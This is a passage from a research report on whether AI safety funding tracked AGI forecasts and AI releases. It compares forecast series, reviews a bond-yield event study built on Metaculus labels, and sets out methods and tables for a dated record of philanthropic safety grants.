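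Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that asking about other panellists makes it possible to score the answers and reward accuracy. This is a reasonable aim, since nobody can objectively score answers about which scenario "best matches" the world. But the institute accepted that it had described the result wrongly, and in December 2025 corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

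Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious and might have pushed people's answers toward faster progress. That scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which Metaculus forecasters didn't expect until 2032. Murphy replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

The wording matters less for measuring change than for estimating the correct probability, because a constant distortion cancels out if the institute repeats a question exactly. But the distortion might not stay constant if panellists change their opinion of each other. After a famous release, a sceptic could give an earlier date because they think colleagues will soon declare AGI, without expecting AI to progress any faster. A safer design would ask panellists for their own forecasts as well as their forecasts of the panel.

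### Forums and small groups

The LessWrong thread of August 2020 can't be used to measure a change in forecasts because there was no earlier round. Its 14 forecasts had a median of June 2047, weighted by readers' votes. The participants were confident enough to publish a full probability distribution on a forum where many readers already worried about AGI, and the votes gave extra weight to participants whom other readers liked.

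One contributor, the Google researcher Alex Irpan, had also made a forecast in 2015, when he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. In 2020, he changed those dates to 2035 and 2045. His 10% date moved ten years and his median moved five, so the median alone would understate how much sooner he thought AGI might come. But GPT-3 came at the end of the five years of AI research between the two forecasts, so the change can't be attributed to GPT-3 alone.

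Forecasts from Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong track records, are more useful because they were published shortly before and after ChatGPT came out. In September 2022, the group gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. On 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, it gave 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the group's median as 2043, so its estimated chance of AGI by the early 2040s had risen from about a third to about a half. The second forecast defined AGI by a demanding Turing test, and a change in the definition or in who took part could explain some of the rise.

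The AI Futures Project, the research group behind Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts, now publishes updates several times a year. The updates are easy to interpret because the same few people forecast similar events each time and explain why their forecasts changed. But they work on AI timelines for a living, so they may notice things that most funders miss. Lifland has also belonged to Samotsvety, so the two groups' forecasts aren't fully independent.

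Two researchers from the project also helped run the AI 2025 survey, whose respondents followed AI closely enough to find and complete a long forecasting questionnaire. Dean and Lifland have about three weeks of answers from before the o3 announcement and a month from after it. No other survey here has answers so close to the announcement. But each person answered only once, so early and late answers could differ because different people gave them. Most of the questions were about AI in 2025, so the survey provides little evidence about AGI dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on those questions as people who expected it later.

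Small groups also show that a milestone can prompt people to change their forecasts without being the reason for the change. Alexander quotes Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, on the fall in the Metaculus median in spring 2022. Kokotajlo thought that people sometimes change their forecasts after considering the arguments more carefully, and that they often do this just after a big release, when everyone is discussing timelines. He had not updated his own Metaculus forecast for two years before returning to it that April and May. An event window would attribute his whole update to PaLM or Gato, although some of it came from two years of evidence and thought.

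### Forecasts from inside a funder

The closest thing to a record of a funder's own beliefs comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2020, it asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to estimate when AI would become transformative. Cotra compared the computing power needed to train such a system with what people would be able to afford. According to Alexander, the median estimate was 2052. Cotra's August 2022 update moved the median to 2040.

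Before ChatGPT's release, a forecast from inside the largest safety funder had already moved by 12 years. Metaculus had also moved by then, but the AI Impacts surveys had not. Cotra gave four reasons for her change, but Alexander thinks only about one and a half of them were about language models being more impressive than expected. The others included a correction to the cost of computing power and a less demanding definition of "transformative". Much of the 12-year shift might therefore be unrelated to milestones.

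Cotra also did not speak for everyone at Open Philanthropy. Grace and colleagues list a 2021 forecast, with a median of 2060, by Holden Karnofsky, then one of the organization's two chief executives. Averaging the forecasts of a funder's staff would be misleading if one of them had more say over the budget.

Hadshar reports that teams in the persuasion tournament cited both Cotra's report and Karnofsky's forecasts as reasons to expect AI sooner. In that case, a funder's beliefs influenced a public forecast, which would make the forecast a proxy for those beliefs rather than a mediator.

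### Which series to use

Five of these sources have enough comparable readings to be worth ranking. The table ranks them from 1 (best) to 5 on how often they provide a reading, how reliably the readings can be compared, and how close the forecasters are to people who fund AI safety.

| Series | Speed | Comparability | Closeness to funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| AI Futures Project updates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
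| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| AI Impacts surveys | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cotra's forecasts | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The sources are fairly easy to rank by speed. For comparability, the panel ranks first because the same people answered the same question. AI Impacts is second because it keeps its wording but draws a new sample. Metaculus is third because its newest forecasters have so much weight, and Cotra is last because the definition of "transformative" changed.

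Closeness is more a matter of judgement. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts work, and Grace and colleagues thank Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger, among others, for their help. Funders evidently cared what AI researchers thought. But they did not simply adopt the researchers' forecasts, since Cotra's moved a long way before the researchers' did. Metaculus fits the timing better, so it ranks slightly higher.

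Forecast series that update quickly matter most for a test built around milestones. Metaculus should supply the dates of changes, and the AI Impacts surveys can be used to check whether the wider field agreed. The AI Futures updates are the best supplement for 2025 and 2026, but they start too late for the earlier episodes. For 2020 to 2022, Cotra's two forecasts are more useful than their low ranks suggest, because they show what someone at a funder believed.

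All of these groups may underestimate AI progress. When Benjamin Todd scored AI forecasts in October 2026, most had predicted too little progress, and superforecasters were further off than AI experts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long software tasks can be, in human working time, for a model to complete them 80% of the time. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

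Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate progress have to keep moving their dates earlier, even without a milestone. Some of the 13-year shift in the AI Impacts surveys could be this kind of correction. To allow for it, a researcher should subtract the change over an ordinary period of the same length from the change around a milestone. Only Metaculus has enough readings to do that for the milestones of 2022 and 2023.

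## A study that used Metaculus to sort AI releases into good and bad news

Metaculus forecasts change often enough to show whether people moved their expected date for AGI earlier or later after a particular AI release. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi used them this way to study US government bonds. Their study is a useful model for a test of safety funding, which would also need AI releases, a forecast series and a financial outcome.

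They chose bonds because long-term interest rates depend on what people expect from the future. Someone who expects AI to make everyone much richer has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects AI to kill everyone. Either belief should reduce demand for bonds and raise their yields (the annual return to a buyer who holds them until they are repaid). Yields instead fell around AI releases.

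### The design

Andrews and Farboodi listed 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Of the seven milestones from GPT-3 to R1, the list includes only ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1-preview.

For each date, they compared the Metaculus median for general AI 15 trading days (about three weeks) before the release with the median 15 trading days after it. They labelled the release FASTER, meaning good news about the pace of AI progress, if the median had moved earlier, and SLOWER if it had moved later. This gave 17 FASTER releases and 13 SLOWER ones.

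The periods around the releases overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 31 trading days would fill 930 days, but there were only about 800 trading days in the whole period. A simple average would count many days more than once, so they used a regression that estimates a typical pattern of daily changes around a release and adds the effects together where windows overlap:

change in yield on day *t* = Σⱼ *α*ⱼ × *N*ⱼ(*t*) + *ε*

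*N*ⱼ(*t*) is the number of releases that came *j* trading days before day *t*, with negative *j* for releases still to come. *α*ⱼ is the typical change in yield *j* days after a release, and *ε* is everything else. For example, 14 November 2025 was two trading days after OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one before xAI's Grok 4.1 and two before Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With 15-day windows, the regression models that day's change as *α*₂ + *α*₋₁ + *α*₋₂ + *ε*. The sum of all the *α*ⱼ is the total change around a typical release.

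To compare good and bad news, they estimated one set of *α*ⱼ for FASTER releases and another for SLOWER ones. This assumes that every release with the same label has the same effect. They accept that this is imperfect but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

### Three ways to rule out chance

Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi needed to know how often they move this much around dates unrelated to AI. They used three tests, each with different assumptions.

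For the permutation test, the study replaced the real release dates with random trading days from the same years, keeping the number of FASTER and SLOWER dates in each year the same. It repeated this 5,000 times and counted how often the random dates produced a result as extreme as the real one. The test assumes that release dates are effectively random within a year, so it doesn't account for a company rushing out a model because a rival has just released one.

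The time-shift test allows for such clusters. It keeps the release dates and labels in place and slides the whole yield series backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it can use only the 22 of the 30 dates that fall on or before 7 July 2025.

The rank correlation test uses the size of each forecast change as well as its direction. It ranks the releases once by how far the Metaculus median moved and once by how far yields moved, then compares how well the two rankings agree with how well random orderings agree.

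Each p-value in the table is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no relationship. The p-values are corrected because Andrews and Farboodi tested 12 bond series at once.

| Releases and test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All, time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| FASTER, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| FASTER, time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
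| SLOWER, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| SLOWER, time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

Across all releases, yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average. The falls were larger around FASTER releases, while the changes around SLOWER ones were small enough to be due to chance. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so a summary by MIT Sloan was wrong to report that prices fell.

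*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* by Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) offers some support for the basic pattern. It used release dates from the same line of research, but with windows of only three days, and measured the natural rate of interest, roughly the real short-term rate that would prevail without temporary shocks. Four estimates of that rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news. Because Christensen and Rudebusch didn't sort the releases into good and bad news, their result can't show whether the Metaculus labels are informative.

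### Did the forecasts add anything?

The forecasts seem to add information that the release dates lack. Based on the dates alone, the fall in yields is moderately significant. Sorting the releases by forecast produces one group with a clearer fall and another with no detectable change.

But Andrews and Farboodi compared each group with random dates, not with the other group. A result can be significant in one group and insignificant in another even if the true effects are the same, especially when the second group is smaller. A more direct test would keep the 30 dates, shuffle the FASTER and SLOWER labels among them many times, and count how often the gap between the groups was at least as large as the real one.

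The rank correlation comes closest to this test. For ten-year inflation-protected bonds, it was 0.61 with the 15-day window and 0.22 with the 30-day window. The higher figure means that yields tended to fall most where the median date moved earlier by the most. The longer window includes more unrelated news, which could explain the drop, but the result still depends on the choice of window.

The 15-day correlation is also probably less certain than its p-value implies. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out a day apart, so their windows share 29 of 30 daily changes in both yields and forecasts, but the test treats them as independent cases.

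The labels have the same problem. Nine of the 16 releases in 2025 were labeled FASTER, even though the general AI median moved later by more than two years during 2025. Five of the 16 came between 30 January and 27 February, when the median was probably moving earlier, so a single change of opinion could have produced several FASTER labels. The time-shift test handles this better because it keeps the clusters intact. Its p-value of 0.030 at 15 days is therefore more convincing than the permutation test's 0.007, though the time-shift test leaves out late 2025.

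The sorting step also came late in the project. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered five AI companies in 2023 and 2024 and reported an average fall in yields of more than 0.12 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi therefore already knew that yields fell around the releases when they sorted them by forecast. The result could still be right, but labelling the releases of 2026 before looking at bond yields would be a stronger test.

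### What the labels measure

A label depends on everything that changed the forecast over about six weeks, including research papers, other companies' models and changes in who was forecasting. Bond yields also respond to other news, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before GPT-4 came out. Andrews and Farboodi checked this by dropping every combination of one, two or three dates. Yields still fell around the remaining FASTER releases, but the falls were not statistically significant for some combinations of two or three. They also controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, and the falls remained significant for longer-term bonds.

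These checks make it less likely that a banking crisis or an inflation report explains the result. They can't show that a forecast moved because of the release in its window rather than a rival's release the week before.

Metaculus may also react too slowly. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the typical release, perhaps because some people had early access to the models. On a Metaculus question with 1,800 forecasters and three new forecasts a day, forecasts made before a release would still carry a little under half the weight in the median three weeks later.

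If slow updating mislabels releases at random, it makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose yields fall by 0.20 percentage points around good news and don't move around bad news, but one label in five is wrong. With equal numbers of good and bad releases, the average fall would be 0.16 points in the FASTER group and 0.04 in the SLOWER group, so the gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.12. Errors that run in one direction are harder to correct for.

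One such error comes from the passage of time, which should move the median later even without news. If forecasters gave general AI a 1% chance of arriving during the six-week window and put 5% on each year around the median, the median would move about five weeks later. A release that gave forecasters no new information would therefore count as SLOWER.

Andrews and Farboodi found some evidence that the SLOWER releases weren't really bad news. They looked at question 384, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Its probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around FASTER releases, but also by 0.5 points around SLOWER ones. They suggest this could explain why yields fell after good news without rising after bad news, since the releases classed as bad news may have been mildly good news.

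The evidence for this is thin. The forecast on question 384 was already near its ceiling by autumn 2023, so the averages depend almost entirely on releases from 2022 and 2023, and only two of the SLOWER releases date from then.

The choice of Metaculus question matters too. In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi looked at how forecasts changed around 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. The weak AGI median tended to move earlier, while the general AI median showed no clear change, so sorting by the weak AGI question would probably have given more FASTER labels. Using the 25% or 75% date for general AI instead of the median gave similar bond results, so the question may matter more than the percentile.

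### A proxy for news

Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus forecasts only as a proxy for the news that arrived around a release. They do not claim that Metaculus moves the bond market, and their method works even if bond traders never see the forecasts.

They also can't explain why good news about AI would lower yields. One possibility is that investors expect less consumption growth. Another, which Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth would make government debt safer, because tax revenue would rise much more than spending. If this were the reason, one might expect the price of insurance against a US government default to fall around FASTER releases, but it didn't clearly fall.

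A third explanation is that AI gains go to wealthy people who save much of the money, partly by buying bonds. The same gains could make donors richer, so safety funding might rise after FASTER releases even if no donor had changed their forecast. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent response in the S&P 500 or in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia around either group of releases, which is mild evidence against a sudden gain in wealth. But neither measure tracks the value of privately held AI companies.

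The direction of the forecast change may also leave out important information about a release. Andrews and Farboodi cite a follow-up study by the economist Daniel Björkegren, who compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. Bond yields fell around closed-weight releases (by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for 30-year bonds) and rose around open-weight ones (by 0.11 to 0.15 points for 30-year bonds). Sorting the same releases by the change in the Metaculus forecast didn't explain the difference.

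All the companies in the study's main sample kept their flagship models closed. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagships were open, yields still fell around FASTER releases, but the evidence was weaker. A researcher studying safety funding should therefore record whether each model was open as well as how the forecast moved. DeepSeek's R1, for example, might alarm a funder for reasons unrelated to AGI dates, since the company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

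### What carries over to grants

The sorting step would work for grants because it doesn't depend on how quickly funders act. A researcher can label each milestone using forecasts alone, before looking at any funding data. It would be sensible to use both AGI questions, subtract the forecast drift expected from the passage of time, and leave a milestone unlabelled if the remaining change is small.

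The 15-day window would be useless for studying grants. Bonds trade every day, but a grant can take months to approve, so almost any grant announced within three weeks of a release was already under way. At the 2025 rate of 16 releases a year, a six-month window would contain about eight, often with different labels, so it makes more sense to sort whole episodes by the net change in the forecast.

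That leaves very few cases for a permutation test. If two of the four episodes were FASTER and two were SLOWER, there would be only six ways to assign the labels. Even if funding matched the labels perfectly, the one-sided p-value would be at least one in six, or about 17%.

The bond results also affect what to expect from safety funding after a SLOWER episode. If those releases were only less encouraging about AI progress, funding needn't fall after them, but it should rise less than after FASTER ones.

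## Building a dated record of safety funding

Researchers can use forecasts to sort AI milestones into good and bad news, but to test whether funders responded, they also need to know how much funders gave and when. Nobody has published a complete record, so researchers have to assemble one from grant databases, announcements and earlier compilations. Small choices in assembling it can determine whether funding appears to rise or fall.

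### Decide what counts

The safety funding total depends heavily on which kinds of work it includes. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a compilation of 323 events from the field's history, puts 2023 grants at $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance (work on AI policy). In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for an AI taskforce, which later became the UK AI Security Institute. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a compilation last updated in January 2025, estimates that safety teams at four AI companies cost another $32 million a year.

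| What the total includes | Total for 2023 |
|---|---|
| Technical research grants | $25 million |
| Plus governance grants | $43 million |
| Plus the British taskforce | about $168 million |
| Plus companies' own safety teams | about $200 million |

The widest total is eight times the narrowest, but the last two steps are uncertain. It was unclear how many years the government would take to spend the £100 million. The company figure is the number of safety staff times their average pay, doubled to cover other costs. It ranges from $19 million to $54 million, and AI companies have grown a great deal since.

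Including field-building, which means training people and drawing them into the field, also changes the totals substantially. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. With security and field-building included, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Its giving therefore more than tripled by the narrow measure and roughly doubled by the broad one. Comparing the narrow 2024 figure with the broad 2025 figure would wrongly show a rise of more than sevenfold.

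*A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion probably results from grants missing from its data. The individual grants it lists for 2024 to mid-2026, from all funders, total about $335 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025.

For this test, the main series should cover philanthropic grants for technical research, governance, security and field-building. Government and company money should go in separate columns, since ministers and companies have other reasons to spend. Some money won't fit in any column, such as the £27 million in UK AISI's Alignment Project, which mixes government, company and philanthropic money. Nobody has published how much each contributor gave.

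### Choose a date

A single grant can have several dates, which may be months or years apart. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the time from first conversation to confirmation at six weeks. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the announcement on 10 July, the same week it was made.

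| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First conversation | No later than the end of May 2026 |
| Decision | No later than 10 July 2026 |
| Public announcement | Week ending 10 July 2026 |
| Entry in the funder's database | Still missing on 1 November 2026 |
| Payment | No public schedule |

Resolution may never receive the full amount, because only $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power, so a good record would list the two parts separately.

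The choice of date can also move a grant into another year. Longterm Wiki (2026) copied a Coefficient Giving record, dated September 2025, of $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, came out in January 2026 and covered commitments from several funders during 2025. Dating grants by announcement would put this money in 2026, and entering both records would count most of it twice.

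The decision date is best for this test because it shows whether a grant was approved before a milestone. If that date isn't public, the announcement date is the latest possible decision date.

Funders vary a lot in how long they take to decide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, so its dates depend more on its own calendar than on the news. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Coefficient Giving had sped up its process that spring, so a researcher can't assume the same delay for its older grants.

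Multi-year grants need a separate rule. In 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $55 million over five years to found CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A researcher can count all $55 million in 2019 or put $11 million in each year from 2019 to 2023. The second method would add a total of $22 million to 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, although the funder committed the money before GPT-3 existed.

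Counting grants when they are committed is therefore better for studying funders' decisions, while spreading them over the grant period is better for studying how much grantees could spend. But counting at commitment also produces misleading drops in the total. Besides its three-year grant to Epoch AI, Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. If neither grantee needs another large grant in 2027, that year's total will be lower even if Coefficient Giving is just as worried about AI.

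### Fill in the years

The table below is in millions of dollars and, where possible, counts the largest funder's grants when they were committed. The third column excludes the largest grant named in the compilations or announcements, but there may have been a larger one, especially in 2021 and 2025.

| Year | Total | Without the largest named grant | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | – | Mainly technical | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
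| 2016 | 6.6 | 1.0 | Mainly technical | same |
| 2017 | 43.2 | 13.2 | Mainly technical | same |
| 2018–2020, 2022 and 2023 | about 144 in all | – | Mainly technical | same, by subtraction |
| 2021 | 81.7 | 70.7 | Mainly technical | same |
| 2023 | 46 | – | Research on risks from advanced AI | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2024 | 63.6 | – | Research on risks from advanced AI | same |
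| 2024 | 168 | – | Technical, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | 351 | 322 | Technical, security and field-building | same |
| 2026 (incomplete) | at least 512 | 352 | Technical, security and field-building | same |

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives Open Philanthropy's total through 2024 as $304.5 million. Subtracting the years that have their own figures, including about $28 million for 2024, leaves $144 million for the other five years, an average of about $29 million a year. Coverage also varies, with a combined technical figure for some years and the funder's full AI total for others. The 2026 minimum is the sum of the Resolution grant announced in July and the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August.

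Because coverage changes, the column is not one continuous series. The two figures for 2024 differ by more than $100 million. The 2023 figure is comparable only with the first of them, and the 2025 figure only with the second.

Most of the jump in 2017 comes from a single grant of $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, for general support. Without it, the 2017 total would have been about twice the 2016 total instead of almost seven times. General support for a developer of advanced AI also arguably isn't safety funding at all. The rise in 2025 is much more robust, since removing the FAR.AI grant lowers the total by only 8%.

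The 2017 figure also depends heavily on how funding is counted. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an earlier estimate of about $9 million for the whole field that year, roughly a fifth of the total for Open Philanthropy alone. That estimate probably counted what organisations spent rather than what funders committed.

The other funders' figures, also in millions of dollars, are less complete:

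| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Coverage and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | 33 | 41 | 35 | All causes, mostly AI; the fund's own chart, via Manifund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | – | 6.7 | 5.4 | 1.2 | All causes; *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, then Manifund |
| FTX Future Fund | about 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AI safety; *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
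| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | under 30 | over 60 | AI grants it directed; Manifund |
| Macroscopic | – | – | – | 30 | Manifund |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | – | – | about 15 | An estimate by Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | – | 10 | Academic safety research; Manifund |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | about 5 | 7.1 | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, then Manifund |
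| AI Safety Fund | – | – | 4.0 | 5.2 | Set up by AI companies; *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| Manifund | – | – | 1.5 | 5.9 | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, then Manifund |

A dash means no separate figure is available, not that the funder gave nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lifetime total of about $216 million leaves roughly $43 million for 2019 to 2022 combined. EA Funds, the parent organisation of the Long-Term Future Fund, puts that fund's total since 2017 at just under $35 million.

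The 2025 figures add up to about $520 million, including $351 million from Coefficient Giving. The 2024 total is $255 million, but three of the 2025 funders have no 2024 figure. Among funders with figures for both years, the total rose from $255 million to $465 million, and Coefficient Giving accounted for 87% of the increase. Without Coefficient Giving and Longview, the total for this group fell slightly, from $57 million to $54 million.

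Even that small fall depends on the source. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts only $19.9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, less than half the amount on the fund's own chart, perhaps because it left out some rounds. With that number, the fund's giving would have risen in 2025.

Funders also give to each other. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023. It also provided $5 million of the US National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme. A researcher should count such money once, preferably under the original donor, because that donor decided to spend it on AI safety.

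### Keep plans apart from grants

Most of the published 2026 figures are expectations, so the table separates them from money that funders have documented. Amounts are again in millions of dollars. The figures come from Manifund, which last updated them on 1 November, except for those from Coefficient Giving's own statements.

| Funder | Documented in 2026 | Expected for the whole year | Basis for the expectation |
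|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | at least 512 | over 1,000 | Its own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | no grant list | 250 | An estimate, based partly on $130 million it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | 200 | A target on a hiring page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | – | up to 100 | Its stated plan for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | about 100 | A job advert |
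| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 63 | 64 | Its published main round |
| Lightcone Commons | no results published | 45 | Its own estimate for its first round |
| Six smaller funders | about 17 | 93 | Mostly estimates |

The six smaller funders are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund (with its predecessor), BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund. The last two only recently began giving on this scale. BlueDot Impact is a training organisation, and the German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September.

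The amounts expected for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, but only about $590 million of that is documented. The documented amount alone already exceeds the 2025 total. A chart comparing the full $1.85 billion with 2025 would show funding more than tripling, even though two-thirds of the 2026 money is still undocumented.

Expected funding can be far too low or far too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. A reader had tentatively put the Future of Life Institute's 2024 giving at $30 million, but *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* now estimates it at about $5 million.

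Manifund's expectation for Longview fell from $350 million in the summer to $200 million in November. Manifund had calculated the summer figure by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025 and a little under half that in 2024, so a total of $89 million would leave almost nothing for the six years before. The $89 million figure was probably out of date, in which case some of the increase happened before 2026.

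Awards can change even after they are published. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main-round total fell by about $1.4 million after the announcement, and the fund publicly withdrew one recommendation.

### Allow for missing grants

Funders often publish grants months after approving them, so databases understate funding for the most recent years. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) therefore scaled up its incomplete figures for 2025. It covered effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and includes many safety funders. The analysis combined four grant databases, removed duplicates and adjusted for inflation, and found that EA funding had declined steadily since 2022.

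A commenter then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI. The revised version added estimates for unpublished grants and figures for two more organisations, and withdrew the conclusion that overall funding was declining. But earlier years didn't get the same additions, so they are hard to compare with recent ones. The analysis also covered causes like global health, so even a real decline wouldn't have shown that AI safety funding fell.

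Even a moderate delay in recording grants can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose a funder gives $100 million one year and $120 million the next, but its database includes only half of the second year's funding. The database will show $60 million for that year, so a 20% rise will look like a 40% fall.

Something similar happened with Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts them at $28 million, which matches the total in the public database when about two months of the year were left. Coefficient Giving later gave the full figure as $46 million. The gap is even larger in 2026. On 1 November, Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed $240.6 million in grants for the year so far, less than the $352 million it had committed in August alone.

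Some grants never appear in the databases, so waiting doesn't solve the whole problem. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy's database generally left out grants it advised for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of Open Philanthropy's funds in 2024 and, according to its later letter, around 20% in 2025. If the database still omits these grants, it will understate growth as more donors join. The Long-Term Future Fund's database also lacks about 123 grants, worth $4.9 million in total.

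Sites that collect other people's data add further gaps. When *EA Grants Database* launched in February 2026, a user noticed that it listed no Coefficient Giving grants after the previous September, though the funder's own pages did. Its creator fixed this, but in data downloaded before the fix, Coefficient Giving would appear to have stopped making grants that autumn.

Trace, a larger database from Manifund (2026), tracks about $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. It is useful for finding grants, but AI assigns most of its cause labels, and its totals for funders that don't report their giving are guesses. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

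A researcher can reduce the problem by saving dated copies of each database and comparing each year's grants after the same delay. For example, the 2025 grants listed in November 2026 should be compared with the 2024 grants listed in November 2025. Old entries can also change. The 2025 total for one Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had moved grants to other years or categories. If a funder publishes an annual total, that figure is usually better than a sum of its listed grants.

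### Mark the breaks

Some jumps in the record have nothing to do with AGI forecasts. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and gave about $32 million to AI safety by August. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* could trace $18.7 million of that to named grants. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November. The bankruptcy process required the return of many donations made after 11 August, so the $32 million estimate leaves out anything after 1 August.

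The fund gave about as much in those few months as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in all of 2023. Its disappearance alone could make total funding fall in 2023, even if every other funder gave more. Using the fund's launch pledge of about $160 million would exaggerate the fall fivefold. A researcher should show 2022 with and without the fund, and check whether other donors replaced its grants in 2023, because that money would look like a response to ChatGPT.

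Staff shortages can also hold funding down. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had limited that work for a year or two, though the team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. If a funder hires more grantmakers, the hiring may cause its giving to jump a year later.

Programme changes make funding harder to track because the same money can reappear under another name. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it also reorganised its work into 13 funds that don't match its old categories. The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed in August 2026. It set aside $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million for the Transformative AI Fund. In September, Coefficient Giving moved its career grants to BlueDot Impact and gave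 it money to run them. Counting both the grant to BlueDot and BlueDot's grants to individuals would include that money twice.

Donors can also switch funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round was nearly twice as large as its 2025 giving, but $29 million of it came from Dustin Moskovitz, who had not funded its earlier rounds. Jaan Tallinn gave $34.1 million, about the same as the fund's 2025 total. Anyone who looked only at the fund would see a surge in enthusiasm, but a record organised by donor would show that Tallinn's giving there had barely changed.

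Investments in companies will soon make the record harder to interpret. When Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies, they now donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) by default, so that they have no financial interest in AI policy. AMF says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. An investment in an AI safety company could therefore appear in the grant records as a donation to fight malaria.

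## Whether funding followed the forecasts or the headlines

Funding for AI safety did not reliably follow either the Metaculus forecasts or the headlines. Philanthropic giving grew most in 2025 and 2026, but the forecast date for general AI moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. In 2026 the same donors also gave far more to global health. The clearest response to headlines came from the British government in 2023.

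### The record side by side

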